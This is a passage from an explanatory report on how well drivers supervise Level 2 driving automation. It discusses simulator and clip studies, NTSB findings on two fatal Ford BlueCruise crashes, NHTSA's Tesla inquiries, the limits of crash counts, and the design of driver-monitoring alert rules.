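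Lee and colleagues found a milder version of the same delay in 48 drivers, who drove through a simulated town at 30 mph both by hand and with hands-off Level 2 automation. Eye-tracking glasses showed that drivers looked at hazards requiring action about equally early in both conditions, but they responded later with automation. The delay was about 1 second, or 13 metres of travel at 30 mph, for a pedestrian stepping out from the left and for a car turning across their path, and about 0.6 seconds for a pedestrian stepping out from the right.

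Most of these drivers' delay came between seeing the hazard and acting on it. They knew that the car could not respond to any hazard, so they had no reason to expect it to brake. However, their instructions were to keep the automation on as much as possible, which may have made them reluctant to step in early.

### People miss hazards more often when hazards are rare

Airport screeners miss a larger share of weapons, and radiologists a larger share of tumours, when these are rare, even though the images themselves are the same. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, tested whether it applies to drivers. They showed people third-of-a-second clips from real dashboard cameras and asked whether each clip contained a hazard that would require a response, such as an animal in the road or a car braking suddenly.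 They told viewers after each answer whether it was right.

In the first experiment, 16 licensed drivers each did one session in which half the clips contained a hazard and another in which only 4% did. They missed 18% of the common hazards and 40% of the rare ones. A later experiment with 32 drivers used lower rates. Drivers missed 37% of hazards when 10% of clips contained one, and 57% when only 1% did. The last figure is imprecise because each driver's 1% session contained only five hazards, but across experiments drivers missed a larger share of hazards when hazards were rarer.

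When hazards were rare, viewers missed more of them because they demanded more evidence before reporting one, not because they had become worse at seeing them. They also raised fewer false alarms, on 1.4% of the harmless clips instead of 8.6%. Demanding more evidence makes sense if the aim is to be right as often as possible. In the 4% session, 20 of the 500 clips contained a hazard. At the observed rates, a viewer would miss about eight hazards and raise about seven false alarms, making 15 mistakes in all. A viewer who reported hazards as readily as in the 50% session would miss only about four but raise 41 false alarms, making 45 mistakes.

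On a road, missed hazards are more dangerous than false alarms. Eight missed hazards could kill several people, while most of the 41 false alarms would only cause a needless tap on the brake.

Knowing about the effect does not seem to prevent it. Before the sessions with 10% and 1% hazards, half the viewers read a warning that ended "if you don't find it often, you often don't find it", but it made no significant difference. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, combined the same data with danger ratings from 48 other drivers. Viewers missed fewer of the most dangerous hazards overall, but with feedback on every answer they still missed at least twice the share of them when hazards were rare.

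This result depends heavily on feedback. Viewers missed 27% of rare hazards and 24% of common ones when Kosovicheva and colleagues stopped telling them whether each answer was right, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Song and Wolfe's reanalysis did find a small effect without feedback. Drivers on real roads aren't told after each decision whether they were right, but they do find out when they have braked unnecessarily.

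A supervising driver may get this kind of feedback all day, because each time the car brakes properly for a slowing lorry, the driver learns there was no need to intervene. The clips tested rare hazards, whereas a supervising driver may see many hazards but very few failures. If the low-prevalence effect works the same way here, the relevant prevalence is how often the car fails to handle a hazard, which may be much less than 1% of the time.

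### How much time the driver has

Each of these mechanisms matters because it uses up time. The driver's time budget can be written as

$$\text{time to spare} = T - (t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{act}})$$

where *T* is the time from when the danger first becomes visible to the last moment at which braking or steering would still avoid a crash.

Suppose a car is travelling at 110 km/h when a stationary vehicle comes into view 150 metres ahead. Stopping on a dry road takes about 67 metres of hard braking, so the driver has to start braking within the first 83 metres, or 2.7 seconds. An attentive driver might need half a second to notice the vehicle, 0.7 seconds to realise that the car is not slowing, and half a second to press the brake, which leaves a second to spare.

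A driver who is looking at a phone for the first two seconds brakes a second too late and hits the vehicle at about 75 km/h. A driver who sees the vehicle at once but spends an extra 1.5 seconds waiting for the car to brake hits it at about 53 km/h. The first driver needed to look up sooner, but an alert about where to look would not have helped the second, who was already looking.

Occasional long glances away from the road account for much of the risk because drivers have so little time to react. In a simulator study of glances at an in-car display, Horrey and Wickens (2007) found that the minority of glances lasting more than about 1.6 seconds accounted for most of the crashes. A driver whose average glance is short can therefore still be unsafe because of a few long ones.

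Takeover times vary in a similar way. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 papers on how long people take to resume driving after a takeover request, measured from the request to the driver's first deliberate use of the steering wheel or pedals. In an analysis of 520 cases from the literature, the average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Within studies, most drivers respond fairly quickly and a few take much longer. If a carmaker designs its warnings around the average, those few drivers won't have enough time.

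Earlier warnings help up to a point, but if the request comes too early, drivers may see nothing wrong and treat it as a false alarm. The driver's other activities also matter, though perhaps less than the situation on the road. In one experiment in the review, young drivers who had nothing else to do took 2.6 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in heavy traffic, while a phone conversation added only 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the type of hazard affected simulator takeovers more than a conversation or a memory task did.

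All of these takeovers began with a signal, but drivers can take much longer to notice a silent failure. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) made a simulated car's steering fail without warning. Drivers' response times depended on how badly the steering had failed and how mentally occupied they were. The model of response times built from these results predicted that drivers would often respond too late in plausible failures. A gradual drift is less dangerous at first than a sharp swerve, but harder to notice.

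In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) exposed 48 drivers to six silent failures each, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. Some drivers had a windscreen display that drew boxes around the objects the car had detected, so a pedestrian without a box was a clue that the car had missed them. These boxes improved awareness more than showing the car's planned path did, and the better takeovers seemed to come from better awareness. Keeping hands on the wheel may also help, as Lee and colleagues cite a study in which drivers reacted faster to silent failures when the system required it.

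### When better automation leads to more crashes

The miss rate is the share of failures needing intervention that the monitor fails to correct in time. If each missed failure leads to a crash, then

$$\text{crash rate} = \text{failure rate} \times \text{miss rate}$$

When engineers make failures *k* times rarer, crashes fall only if the share of failures that the driver misses grows by a factor of less than *k*. The invented numbers below show how improving the machine could make the car and driver together less safe.

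| One failure every | Share the driver misses | One crash every |
|---|---|---|
| 100 miles | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 miles |
| 10,000 miles | 1 in 5 | 50,000 miles |
| 100,000 miles | 1 in 2 | 200,000 miles |
| 1,000,000 miles | All of them | 1,000,000 miles |

In the first row, the driver has to correct the car several times a week and learns never to trust it. In the second row, failures are 100 times rarer, but the driver has come to expect none and is 200 times as likely to miss one when it happens, so the number of crashes doubles.

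This trend has a limit, because a driver can't miss more than 100% of the failures. Once failures are rarer than one every 100,000 miles, the car crashes less often than in the first row even if its driver is asleep. The danger is greatest when the car fails rarely enough for the driver to relax but still too often to do without a driver.

The clip experiments suggest that the low-prevalence effect alone is too weak to double the crashes. When Kosovicheva and colleagues made hazards ten times rarer, from 10% of clips to 1%, the miss rate rose only about 1.6 times, so the number of missed hazards fell from about 37 to six per 1,000 clips. For crashes to increase, a driver would have to miss very few failures to begin with, and the other mechanisms would have to raise the miss rate a good deal. Overreliance seems most likely to do this, because a driver who has stopped watching will miss almost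 every silent, fast failure.

Without a count of the failures that drivers caught, it is hard to tell whether any car on sale has become more dangerous in this way. The formula also leaves out crashes with other causes, such as a monitor grabbing the wheel unnecessarily.

### When the car and the driver miss the same thing

The miss rate in the formula has to be the rate at which drivers miss the car's own failures. Multiplying the car's failure rate by the rate at which drivers miss hazards in general will give the wrong answer if the same conditions are hard for both the car and the driver.

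Suppose a car comes upon 1,000 obstacles, 900 by day and 100 at night. The car and the driver each miss 1% of the obstacles by day and 20% at night, so each misses 2.9% overall. If their mistakes are unrelated within the day and within the night, they will both miss an average of four obstacles at night (20% of 20% of 100) and 0.09 by day. That total is nearly five times the 0.8 we would get by multiplying their overall rates, and almost all of it comes from the tenth of the obstacles met at night.

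Darkness can affect both the machine and the driver because cameras and eyes rely on light. In San Antonio, a Ford using BlueCruise hit a stationary car at night. Lee and colleagues found that darkness delayed drivers' first look at pedestrians coming from the left by about half a second. It made no clear difference to when drivers first looked at the other hazards, or to how soon they acted when action was needed. The simulated town in the study had streetlights, so an unlit motorway may well be worse.

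Unfamiliar situations are another weakness that the driver shares with the software. A situation too rare to appear in the software's training data may well be new to the driver too. The car can make this worse by driving on smoothly when its software has misjudged the scene, which gives the driver the impression that nothing is wrong.

People and software have different weaknesses, so a monitor is most useful in situations that software handles badly and people handle well. In 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs and cones that would have been obvious to most drivers. A company could estimate how much the weaknesses overlap by testing people on situations in which its own cars have failed, rather than on a general set of hazards.

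### How far the results apply to real roads

Experiments probably make people look better at catching rare failures than they are, because participants usually expect something to happen and hazards are more frequent than on the road. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, a real or possible hazard appeared about once a minute. Even the clip viewers' 1% rate is high compared with a failure that an owner meets once a year. Other features of the experiments may make people look worse. The clip viewers saw the road for only a third of a second, and simulator participants know that a mistake will not hurt them, so they may take less care than they would if their lives were at stake.

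The few direct comparisons with real cars give reason to be cautious about the experimental numbers. The review by Liang and colleagues includes 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, which took an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the wider literature. The manufacturers' drivers were probably trained and already watching the road, whereas many experiments gave people another task. Cabrall et al. (2016) found little overlap between classic laboratory vigilance tests and the tasks in driving experiments, and major differences in method between simulator and on-road studies. The mechanisms are well enough established to expect them in real cars, but figures such as 57% or 21% aren't estimates of any real driver's miss rate.

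The best-known evidence that drivers can stay attentive while supervising automation is *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019). Fridman and colleagues at MIT filmed Tesla owners in their own cars over about 323,000 miles, including 112,000 with Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, switched on. They examined nearly 19,000 occasions when Autopilot was switched off and concluded that the drivers had kept up a relatively high degree of "functional vigilance", which means they still noticed and responded to situations the system could not handle. Because these were ordinary trips over a long period, the result seriously challenges the idea that people cannot supervise automation.

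The study is less informative about rare failures. Its drivers were volunteers who knew cameras were recording them, and as early adopters they may have been unusually interested in what the system could do. The mileage was also small for this purpose. Even if the drivers had missed no dangerous failures, the rule from the last section would put the upper limit on their rate of misses at one every 37,000 miles, while human drivers in the independent study of Waymo's record crashed about once every 250,000 miles.

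Drivers using the Autopilot of that period also got a lot of practice at taking over. According to the study's figures, they returned to manual driving about once every six miles. Many of those occasions must have been routine, such as leaving a motorway, but on others the drivers were correcting the car's mistakes. Drivers who frequently correct a car have good reason to keep watching it, so we cannot infer from their record how they would supervise one that fails once a year.

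## What have crashes shown about drivers who supervise their own cars?

In the crashes that US investigators have reconstructed in most detail, the drivers had time to avoid the hazard but were not paying attention to the road, and their cars did not respond either. The best evidence comes from two fatal crashes in early 2024, in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise ran into stationary vehicles. Each car had a camera pointed at the driver, and its software rated the driver as attentive throughout the five seconds before impact.

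Individual crashes can show how supervision fails, but not how often it fails or whether partial automation makes driving safer overall. Answering those questions requires data on crash rates, and the US data are poor.

### San Antonio: a driver looking at the navigation screen

On 24 February 2024, a man was driving his Ford home from San Antonio to Houston on Interstate 10 with BlueCruise in hands-free mode. He had bought the car new, and it had covered almost 12,000 miles. He was following directions on the centre screen to a charging station. At 9:48 p.m. the car hit a Honda that was stopped in the middle lane, killing the Honda's driver. The NTSB found that the Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) in a 70 mph zone, and that neither the driver nor the car had braked or steered to avoid the crash.

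The Honda should not have been hard to see. The road was straight, dry and lit, and the view was clear for the last 1,300 feet (about 400 metres), which the Ford took about 12 seconds to cover. At least some of the Honda's lights were probably on. Another driver, who estimated that she came upon the Honda 5 to 15 seconds before the crash, changed lanes in time. However, light traffic gave drivers less reason to expect a stopped car, and at night it can take a moment to tell a stationary car from a moving one.

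The Ford chimed and displayed a warning 29 seconds before impact and again 8 seconds before. Each alert meant the driver had looked away from the road for at least five continuous seconds. At the second alert, the Honda was in view about 270 metres away. Hard braking would have stopped the car in about 80 metres, so the driver had more than five seconds to look up, recognise the danger and start braking.

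The camera recorded where he looked instead. The distances in the table assume a steady 74.7 mph.

| Time before impact | Where the driver looked | For how long | Distance to the Honda at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 s | Centre screen | 1.4 s | 167 m |
| 3.6 s | Road | 0.4 s | 120 m |
| 3.2 s | Centre screen | 1.6 s | 107 m |
| 1.6 s | Road | 0.4 s | 53 m |
| 1.2 s | Centre screen | 1.0 s | 40 m |
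| 0.2 s | Road | 0.2 s | 7 m |

The driver looked at the road for one second in total. Braking alone could have prevented the crash until about 2.4 seconds before impact, a moment that fell during his longest look at the screen. He told police at the scene, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." About two weeks later he told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

### How a 0.2-second glance reset the alert

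Ford's driver monitoring system uses a camera and software to judge whether the driver is attentive. Its five-second count of time spent looking away from the road restarted whenever the driver glanced back for at least 0.2 seconds. In the last five seconds before the crash, the driver never looked at the screen for more than 1.6 seconds at a time, so the count never came close to five. The system gave no alert and rated him attentive, with medium to high confidence.

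In principle, a driver could look at the road for 0.2 seconds in every five and never receive an alert. The rule limits the length of each look away but sets no minimum for the looks back, which may be too short for the driver to see anything. Each of the San Antonio driver's looks at the screen was also shorter than the two-second maximum recommended in NHTSA's guidelines for in-car displays, but together they were dangerous. The NTSB calculated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Under Europe's consumer safety ratings, a car should warn the driver after a total of 10 seconds in 30.

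A stricter timer might not have saved the Honda's driver, because an alert can make a driver look at the road without making him study what is there. The alert eight seconds before impact came early enough, and the supervising driver must have looked up at least briefly to silence it, but three seconds later he was looking at the screen again.

### Philadelphia: a driver facing forward

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, another Mach-E was travelling hands-free at 72 mph through a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, where the speed limit was 45 mph. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The drivers of the Elantra and the Prius both died; one was standing beside the cars and the other was getting out. Again, neither the Ford nor its driver braked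 or steered.

The Philadelphia driver had less time. The road curved, and the NTSB calculated that the Elantra would have been visible from about 524 feet (160 metres), or five seconds away at the Ford's speed. To stop in time, she had to start braking within about 2.7 seconds of that point, compared with about 6.5 seconds if she had been driving at 45 mph. Her actual time may have been shorter, because a car ahead of her swerved around the stopped vehicles shortly before the crash and could have hidden them until then. Ford's equipment recorded only two seconds of data on the vehicles ahead, too little for investigators to tell whether it did.

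From a later hospital test, the NTSB estimated that the driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, about twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania law presumes a driver is impaired. She had also used cannabis, which may have made the impairment worse. Ford had not designed the monitoring system to detect alcohol or drowsiness.

Twenty-six seconds before the crash, the car alerted the driver for looking away. But throughout the last five seconds, the system recorded her gaze on the windscreen with high confidence. An image from two seconds before impact shows her upright with her eyes open, holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had a man look at a phone held in the same position in another Mach-E, the system consistently recorded him as looking at the road. The camera is on the steering column, facing the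 driver, so it cannot see an object held above the wheel.

The NTSB only inferred that the driver was using her phone. Her phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, and the agency could not examine the phone for other activity. It also could not interview her or find out how well she knew BlueCruise. It inferred overreliance from the earlier alert and from the way she seemed to be holding the phone. The evidence of overreliance is weaker than in San Antonio, where the driver was sober and knew the system. With that much alcohol in her blood, she might have hit the Elantra even in a car with no automation.

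### What the NTSB blamed on the drivers and on Ford

In both cases the NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause and part of Ford's design as a contributing factor.

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Probable cause | The driver did not respond because of distraction, likely by the navigation screen, stemming from overreliance on BlueCruise | The driver did not respond because of alcohol, perhaps worsened by cannabis, and distraction, likely by a phone, stemming from overreliance and misuse |
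| Contribution from Ford's design | The partial automation and emergency braking could not detect and respond to the stationary car | BlueCruise allowed excessive speed, even in a work zone, because Ford had not properly integrated it with the car's speed-limit system |
| Other contributions | The Honda was standing in a traffic lane, possibly because its driver was drunk | The driver was travelling about 27 mph over the limit |

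Ford's cruise control does not respond to stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph, as it was in San Antonio. In Philadelphia, the car had a feature that reads speed-limit signs and adjusts the cruising speed, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it. The NTSB concluded from the car's speed that the feature was off. Even with it on, the driver could have set it to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph, allowing 65 mph in the work zone. BlueCruise did not require more attention or a lower speed in work zones unless the lanes became too narrow for it.

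Neither statement of probable cause mentions the driver monitoring system. The NTSB criticised the resetting timer and the system's inability to detect phones in separate findings, and recommended that Ford fix both in new vehicles. It also objected that drivers could switch off automatic emergency braking while using BlueCruise, though neither of these drivers had done so.

Ford replied that the investigation "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to CarPro's *NTSB Cites Driver Inattention in BlueCruise Fatal Crashes* (2026). This doesn't answer the NTSB's main criticisms, which were about how Ford had designed the system. Ford also called alcohol "a key factor in these incidents". That is true of the Ford driver in Philadelphia, but in San Antonio the drunk driver was in the stopped Honda, and police found no sign that the Ford's driver was intoxicated.

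Ford's claim that BlueCruise is comparable to many competitors' systems is better supported. The NTSB credited Ford with limiting hands-free driving to suitable mapped highways and with monitoring drivers' eyes. According to CBT News, the board concluded that the crashes would still have happened with an updated version of BlueCruise. NHTSA had three open investigations into BlueCruise when the board met in March 2026.

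### Earlier crashes with Tesla's Autopilot

The NTSB had already investigated several crashes involving Autopilot. In 2016, a Tesla in Williston, Florida, drove into the side of a lorry crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. It was the first fatal crash with partial automation that the NTSB investigated. In 2018, a Tesla in Culver City, California, hit a parked fire engine, and another in Mountain View, California, steered into a motorway barrier while its driver was playing a game on a phone. In 2019, a Tesla in Delray Beach, Florida, hit a crossing lorry, much as in Williston. An Autopilot crash in Key Largo the same year later went before a jury.

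These Teslas monitored attention by sensing whether the driver was turning the wheel slightly. In Williston, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the sensor detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds of that time. After that crash, the NTSB asked six carmakers to find a better way to tell whether drivers were engaged, and to prevent their systems from running in conditions they were not designed for. In each of its earlier investigations, the NTSB had found that the probable cause included inattention or distraction due to overreliance.

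Ford did not make Level 2 cars in 2017, so the NTSB did not send it these recommendations. By 2022 Ford's cars had a version of both safeguards, yet two drivers still failed to respond in much the same way. A wheel sensor can detect a hand on the wheel, and a camera can detect roughly where the eyes are pointing, but neither can detect whether the driver has understood that the car ahead is not moving.

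The NTSB found that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in its earlier cases, so better instructions alone would probably not have prevented them. Overreliance also seems to be common among drivers who have not crashed. The NTSB cites a survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, of owners of Level 2 cars from three manufacturers. Depending on the manufacturer, 12% to 52% of owners were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. Investigators would therefore often find overreliance after a crash even if it had played little part. The gaze record from San Antonio is valuable because it links the driver's inattention to the crash second by second.

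### NHTSA's inquiries into Tesla's supervised system

Tesla's current system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), does much more than the Autopilot of 2016, including turning at junctions and stopping at traffic lights. NHTSA is investigating whether it does these things safely and whether it warns the driver when it can't.

The most advanced inquiry concerns poor visibility. According to Just Auto, NHTSA opened it in October 2024 and upgraded it in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, which is required before the agency can pursue a recall. The opening document from NHTSA (2026) covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars and describes the problem as a failure to detect that poor visibility has degraded the system and to warn the driver appropriately.

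NHTSA lists nine crashes in this inquiry, one of them fatal. Tesla has updated the software that detects degraded vision, but by its own analysis the update might have affected only three of the nine, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026). In July NHTSA requested more data from Tesla in a letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which raises the possibility that the system does not alert drivers "with sufficient time to respond". The nine crashes, among 3.2 million cars, are only the ones that NHTSA has connected with poor visibility, and they leave out the failures that drivers caught.

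A second inquiry, opened in October 2025, covers 2.88 million cars and concerns traffic violations such as running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. According to a Xinhua report carried by Sina Auto, *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), NHTSA began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. Red lights are hard to supervise because the driver may expect the car to brake as usual and keep waiting until it is already in the junction. Electrek reports that NHTSA is also investigating gaps in Tesla's crash reporting.

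### Fatal crashes in the 2026 filings

Tesla reported 236 crashes involving its Level 2 systems in July 2026, its highest monthly total so far, according to *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026). Four were fatal, killing seven people. Tesla marked all four as "Verified Engaged", meaning data from the car confirmed that the system had been on.

In one of them, a Model 3 being used for ride-hailing turned left in front of a motorcycle in Upper Marlboro, Maryland, shortly after midnight on 12 July. Both people on the motorcycle and a passenger in the Tesla died. Maryland State Police said that the Tesla had failed to give way. Tesla reported in its filing that the car was turning left at 20 mph.

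In the autumn, Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, reported that a man died after a Tesla crossed the central reservation of Route 55 in New Jersey. In November, Hill and Parkinson reported three more fatal crashes with Autopilot or Full Self-Driving engaged.

These filings do not show that the software caused the crashes. NHTSA's order covers crashes in which the system was on at any point in the last 30 seconds, so a driver could have switched it off or overridden it before the dangerous moment. In the four July cases, Tesla withheld the narrative and the other details that companies may ask NHTSA to keep confidential. Lambert identified the crashes by matching the remaining details to police statements and news reports. Outsiders can learn that people died and that the system had recently been on, but not whether it made the turn in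 Upper Marlboro or what the driver was doing. In San Antonio, investigators answered such questions by removing the car's recording modules.

### What crash counts cannot show

Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla filed 2,439 reports of crashes involving partial automation, about 85% of the total from all carmakers. Ford filed 35. These counts do not show that Tesla's system is about 70 times as dangerous as Ford's.

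Much of the gap comes from how companies find out about crashes. Tesla's cars report them automatically over a data link, and the NTSB found that this was the source of 83% of Tesla's reports. Most other carmakers rely far more on complaints, insurance claims and the news. If we leave out every crash that a company learned of over a data link, Tesla's share of the reports falls from 85% to roughly 55%. This correction is rough, because companies would have learned of some of the omitted crashes in other ways.

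The two BlueCruise crashes show how easily a company can miss even a fatal crash. Ford's data programmes did not alert the company when an airbag went off. Ford learned about the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an owners' forum that Ford staff monitor. It learned about the Philadelphia crash after a month, from the NTSB, which knew only because a state police officer had called to ask about BlueCruise. These were two of the three fatal crashes Ford has reported.

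Level 2 capability came on 54% of 2023-model cars from a group of large manufacturers that did not include Tesla. With so many of these cars on the road, many crashes have probably gone unreported. The NTSB recommended in 2026 that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to notify their makers automatically of any crash that the reporting order covers.

Even a complete count of crashes would not give a crash rate without the number of miles driven with the system on. The NTSB asked NHTSA in 2017 to require carmakers to report those miles, but NHTSA never did. Tesla's monthly total of reported crashes rose from 135 in March 2026 to 236 in July. If its owners drove the same number of miles with the system on in both months, the crash rate rose by 75%, but if they drove twice as many in July, it fell. The total also includes Teslas that other drivers ran into, because the reporting order applies no matter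 who was at fault.

### Whether partial automation lowers crash rates

The best way around these gaps is to compare similar cars with and without the system. Jessica Cicchino of the IIHS did this in a 2024 study of Nissan Rogues (model years 2017–2019) and BMWs (2013–2017). Some had partial automation, and the rest had only crash-avoidance features such as forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. After allowing for differences such as headlight quality, Cicchino found that the cars with partial automation did not have lower crash rates. According to the NTSB, the IIHS concluded that these systems were mainly a convenience.

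This is good evidence against a large safety benefit from those systems, but the study could easily have missed a small one because it compared cars that had the feature, whether or not the driver was using it. If owners used it for 10% of their driving and it prevented a fifth of the crashes they would otherwise have had in those miles, their total would fall by only about 2%, which would be very hard to detect. For the same reason, the study cannot rule out a modest increase in risk while the system is on. The cars are also old by 2026 standards, and their systems did much less of the driving than Tesla's does now.

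Tesla says its supervised system makes driving much safer. The company publishes figures in which cars using the system travel several times as far between crashes as the average American car. The main questions about these figures are whether they leave out crashes and whether the comparison is fair.

Tesla's count may miss some crashes because it depends on data from the cars. Senator Markey's office objected in a letter that Tesla has reportedly received no data from several fatal crashes, so its "self-selected dataset" may undercount some of the most serious ones. This is plausible because a violent impact can destroy the equipment that should report it. In the San Antonio crash, the Ford's main BlueCruise module recorded no data from the crash, and Ford suggested that it had suddenly lost power.

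However, missing crashes are unlikely to explain the whole difference. If Tesla's cars appeared to go five times as far between crashes but were really no safer than average, four out of every five crashes would have to be missing. Automatic reporting is very unlikely to miss that large a share of all crashes. But missing crashes could still seriously distort the figures for fatal crashes, because there are so few of them.

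The choice of comparison is probably the bigger problem. The average American car is older than the average Tesla and less likely to have automatic emergency braking, which reduces crashes whether or not the car is steering itself. Drivers also choose when to use the system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car crashes once every 2 million miles on motorways and once every 500,000 miles on other roads, and that automation makes no difference on either. If 90% of the automated miles but only 30% of the manual ones are on motorways, the car will average about 1.5 million miles between crashes with automation and 650,000 without it. Automation would appear to make the car more than twice as safe, only because more of the automated miles were on motorways.

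Separating motorways from other roads removes that bias, but drivers may still switch the system off in heavy rain or confusing roadworks, so the most dangerous miles are counted as manual driving. A fairer test would compare the same models on the same roads in similar weather, with the system on and off. It would also count a crash against the system if the driver had taken over just beforehand. Tesla's cars collect much of the data needed, but outside researchers cannot run this test from public filings, which omit the mileage and often the description of the crash.

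## Can a car keep its driver attentive?

A car can usually get its driver to look at the road, but it cannot detect whether the driver has understood what is there. The two fatal BlueCruise crashes exposed flaws in driver monitoring that could be fixed, such as a timer that restarts after a 0.2-second glance at the road. Fixing them would do little to help a driver who is already watching the road and waiting for the car to brake.

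### From a camera image to a stopped car

The older way to monitor a driver is to measure torque, the twisting force that hands put on the steering wheel. BlueCruise's hands-required mode measures torque and also uses a camera. According to the NTSB, it displays an alert if the driver applies no torque for 15 seconds. A torque sensor cannot detect where the driver is looking, and a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a phone.

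A camera-based system uses an image of the driver's face to estimate which way the head and eyes are pointing, then assigns the gaze to a zone. Ford's zones include the windscreen, the instrument display, the centre screen, the side windows and the footwells. Drivers count as attentive only when their gaze is in the windscreen zone.

A system that monitors drivers' attention needs to track their eyes as well as their heads. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, calls drivers who turn their heads "owls" and those who move only their eyes "lizards". The San Antonio driver was closer to a lizard. An image from two seconds before impact shows him facing forward with his head turned slightly to the right, while the gaze record shows he was looking at the centre screen. A system that tracked only his head might have classed him as watching the road.

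In the Fords that the NTSB examined, a driver who looks away from the windscreen for five seconds gets a visual alert and a chime. If the driver is looking at the instrument display, the visual alert appears there first and the chime follows three seconds later. If the driver still does not look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration.

Finally the car brakes to 10 km/h, or to a complete stop if it cannot detect the lane lines. This protects people from a car whose driver has passed out, but it can leave a nearly stationary vehicle on a motorway, the kind of hazard both Fords hit. Euro NCAP therefore gives extra credit to cars that stop somewhere safer.

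Some systems also lock out a driver who keeps looking away. Euro NCAP's *Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) awards bonus points to cars that disable assisted driving for the rest of the journey after three distractions within 30 minutes. The San Antonio driver's car recorded two chime alerts in about 25 minutes, one short of that limit.

All of this depends on the camera having a clear view. To earn points under Euro NCAP's *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), a system must work for drivers aged 16 to 80 and of every skin tone, in bright daylight and near darkness. It does not have to work when very dark sunglasses or a hand at the top of the wheel block the camera's view, but it must warn the driver within ten seconds that it has stopped working.

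### What a gaze camera cannot detect

Gaze shows where a driver is looking but not whether they are paying attention. In experiments by Victor and colleagues, some drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at because they expected the car to deal with it. A gaze timer would not have sounded for those drivers, or for one who was daydreaming while facing the road.

A camera system may also be wrong about what the driver is looking at. In the NTSB's phone test, the Ford's software classified looks at the phone as looks at the road, although it correctly detected looks at markers just below the windscreen.

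Drowsiness and drunkenness are even harder to detect. Ford's separate drowsiness detector looks for changes in how the driver steers, so it doesn't work during hands-free driving, when a sleepy driver has least to do. Cameras can look for closing eyelids instead. Euro NCAP treats an eye closure of one to two seconds as a microsleep and three seconds or more as sleep. It also offers a few points for detecting impairment by alcohol or drugs.

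### Three alert rules applied to the San Antonio crash

An alert rule can limit how long a driver looks away at one time, limit the total over a longer period, or require a proper look back at the road before the count restarts. The San Antonio crash shows how much the choice matters. The driver looked at the centre screen for four of the last five seconds, in glances of 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. The driver looked back at the road for 0.4 seconds after each of the first two glances and 0.2 seconds after the third.

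For the preceding half-minute, the car's record shows only that alerts sounded 29 and 8 seconds before impact, each after the driver had looked away for at least five seconds. In the table, we assume that each look away lasted exactly five seconds and ended with the alert, and that the driver watched the road the rest of the time.

| Alert rule | When it would have fired, in seconds before impact | What happens in the last five seconds |
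|---|---|---|
| One look away of 5 s, cleared by 0.2 s on the road (Ford's rule) | 29 and 8 | No alert; the longest look away is 1.6 s |
| One look away of 3 s | 31 and 10 | No alert, for the same reason |
| 10 s away in any 30 s, never cleared | 8 | The total stays at 10 s or more until impact |
| 10 s away in any 30 s, cleared by 2 s on the road | Never | No alert; the count reaches only 4 s |
| 3 s away in total, cleared only by 2 s on the road | 31, 10 and 1.6 | Alert at the end of the second look at the screen |

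Shortening the limit from five seconds to three would have made the alerts come two seconds earlier, but would not have caught the repeated short looks just before the crash. Adding up the time spent looking away catches them only if nothing resets the total. The fourth row is close to Euro NCAP's rule as the NTSB describes it. Under that rule, a driver who watched the road for two seconds after the alert could then have looked at the screen as the driver in the crash did without setting off another alert.

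That result is less favourable to Euro NCAP's rule than one based on the NTSB's figures would be. The agency put the driver's time looking away at 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, but it counted all of the first long look, at least four seconds of which came before that period. Only about 10 seconds of looking away within the period are documented. The driver may well have looked away at other times, in which case a rule based on accumulated time would have been triggered earlier.

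The last rule in the table combines a short limit with a demanding reset, and it is the only one that would have triggered a new alert in the final five seconds. That alert would have come 1.6 seconds before impact, too late for braking alone to prevent the crash, which was possible only until about 2.4 seconds before impact. The rule's main benefit would have come earlier, because to stop the alert that began 10 seconds before impact, the driver would have had to watch the road for a full two seconds with the Honda in view.

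If the count cleared only after the driver had watched the road for two seconds, the alarm would sometimes sound for careful drivers in busy traffic, because they also look away often to check mirrors or read their speed.

### What ratings and regulations require in 2026

Europe has compulsory rules and voluntary ratings for driver monitoring, while the United States has only voluntary ratings.

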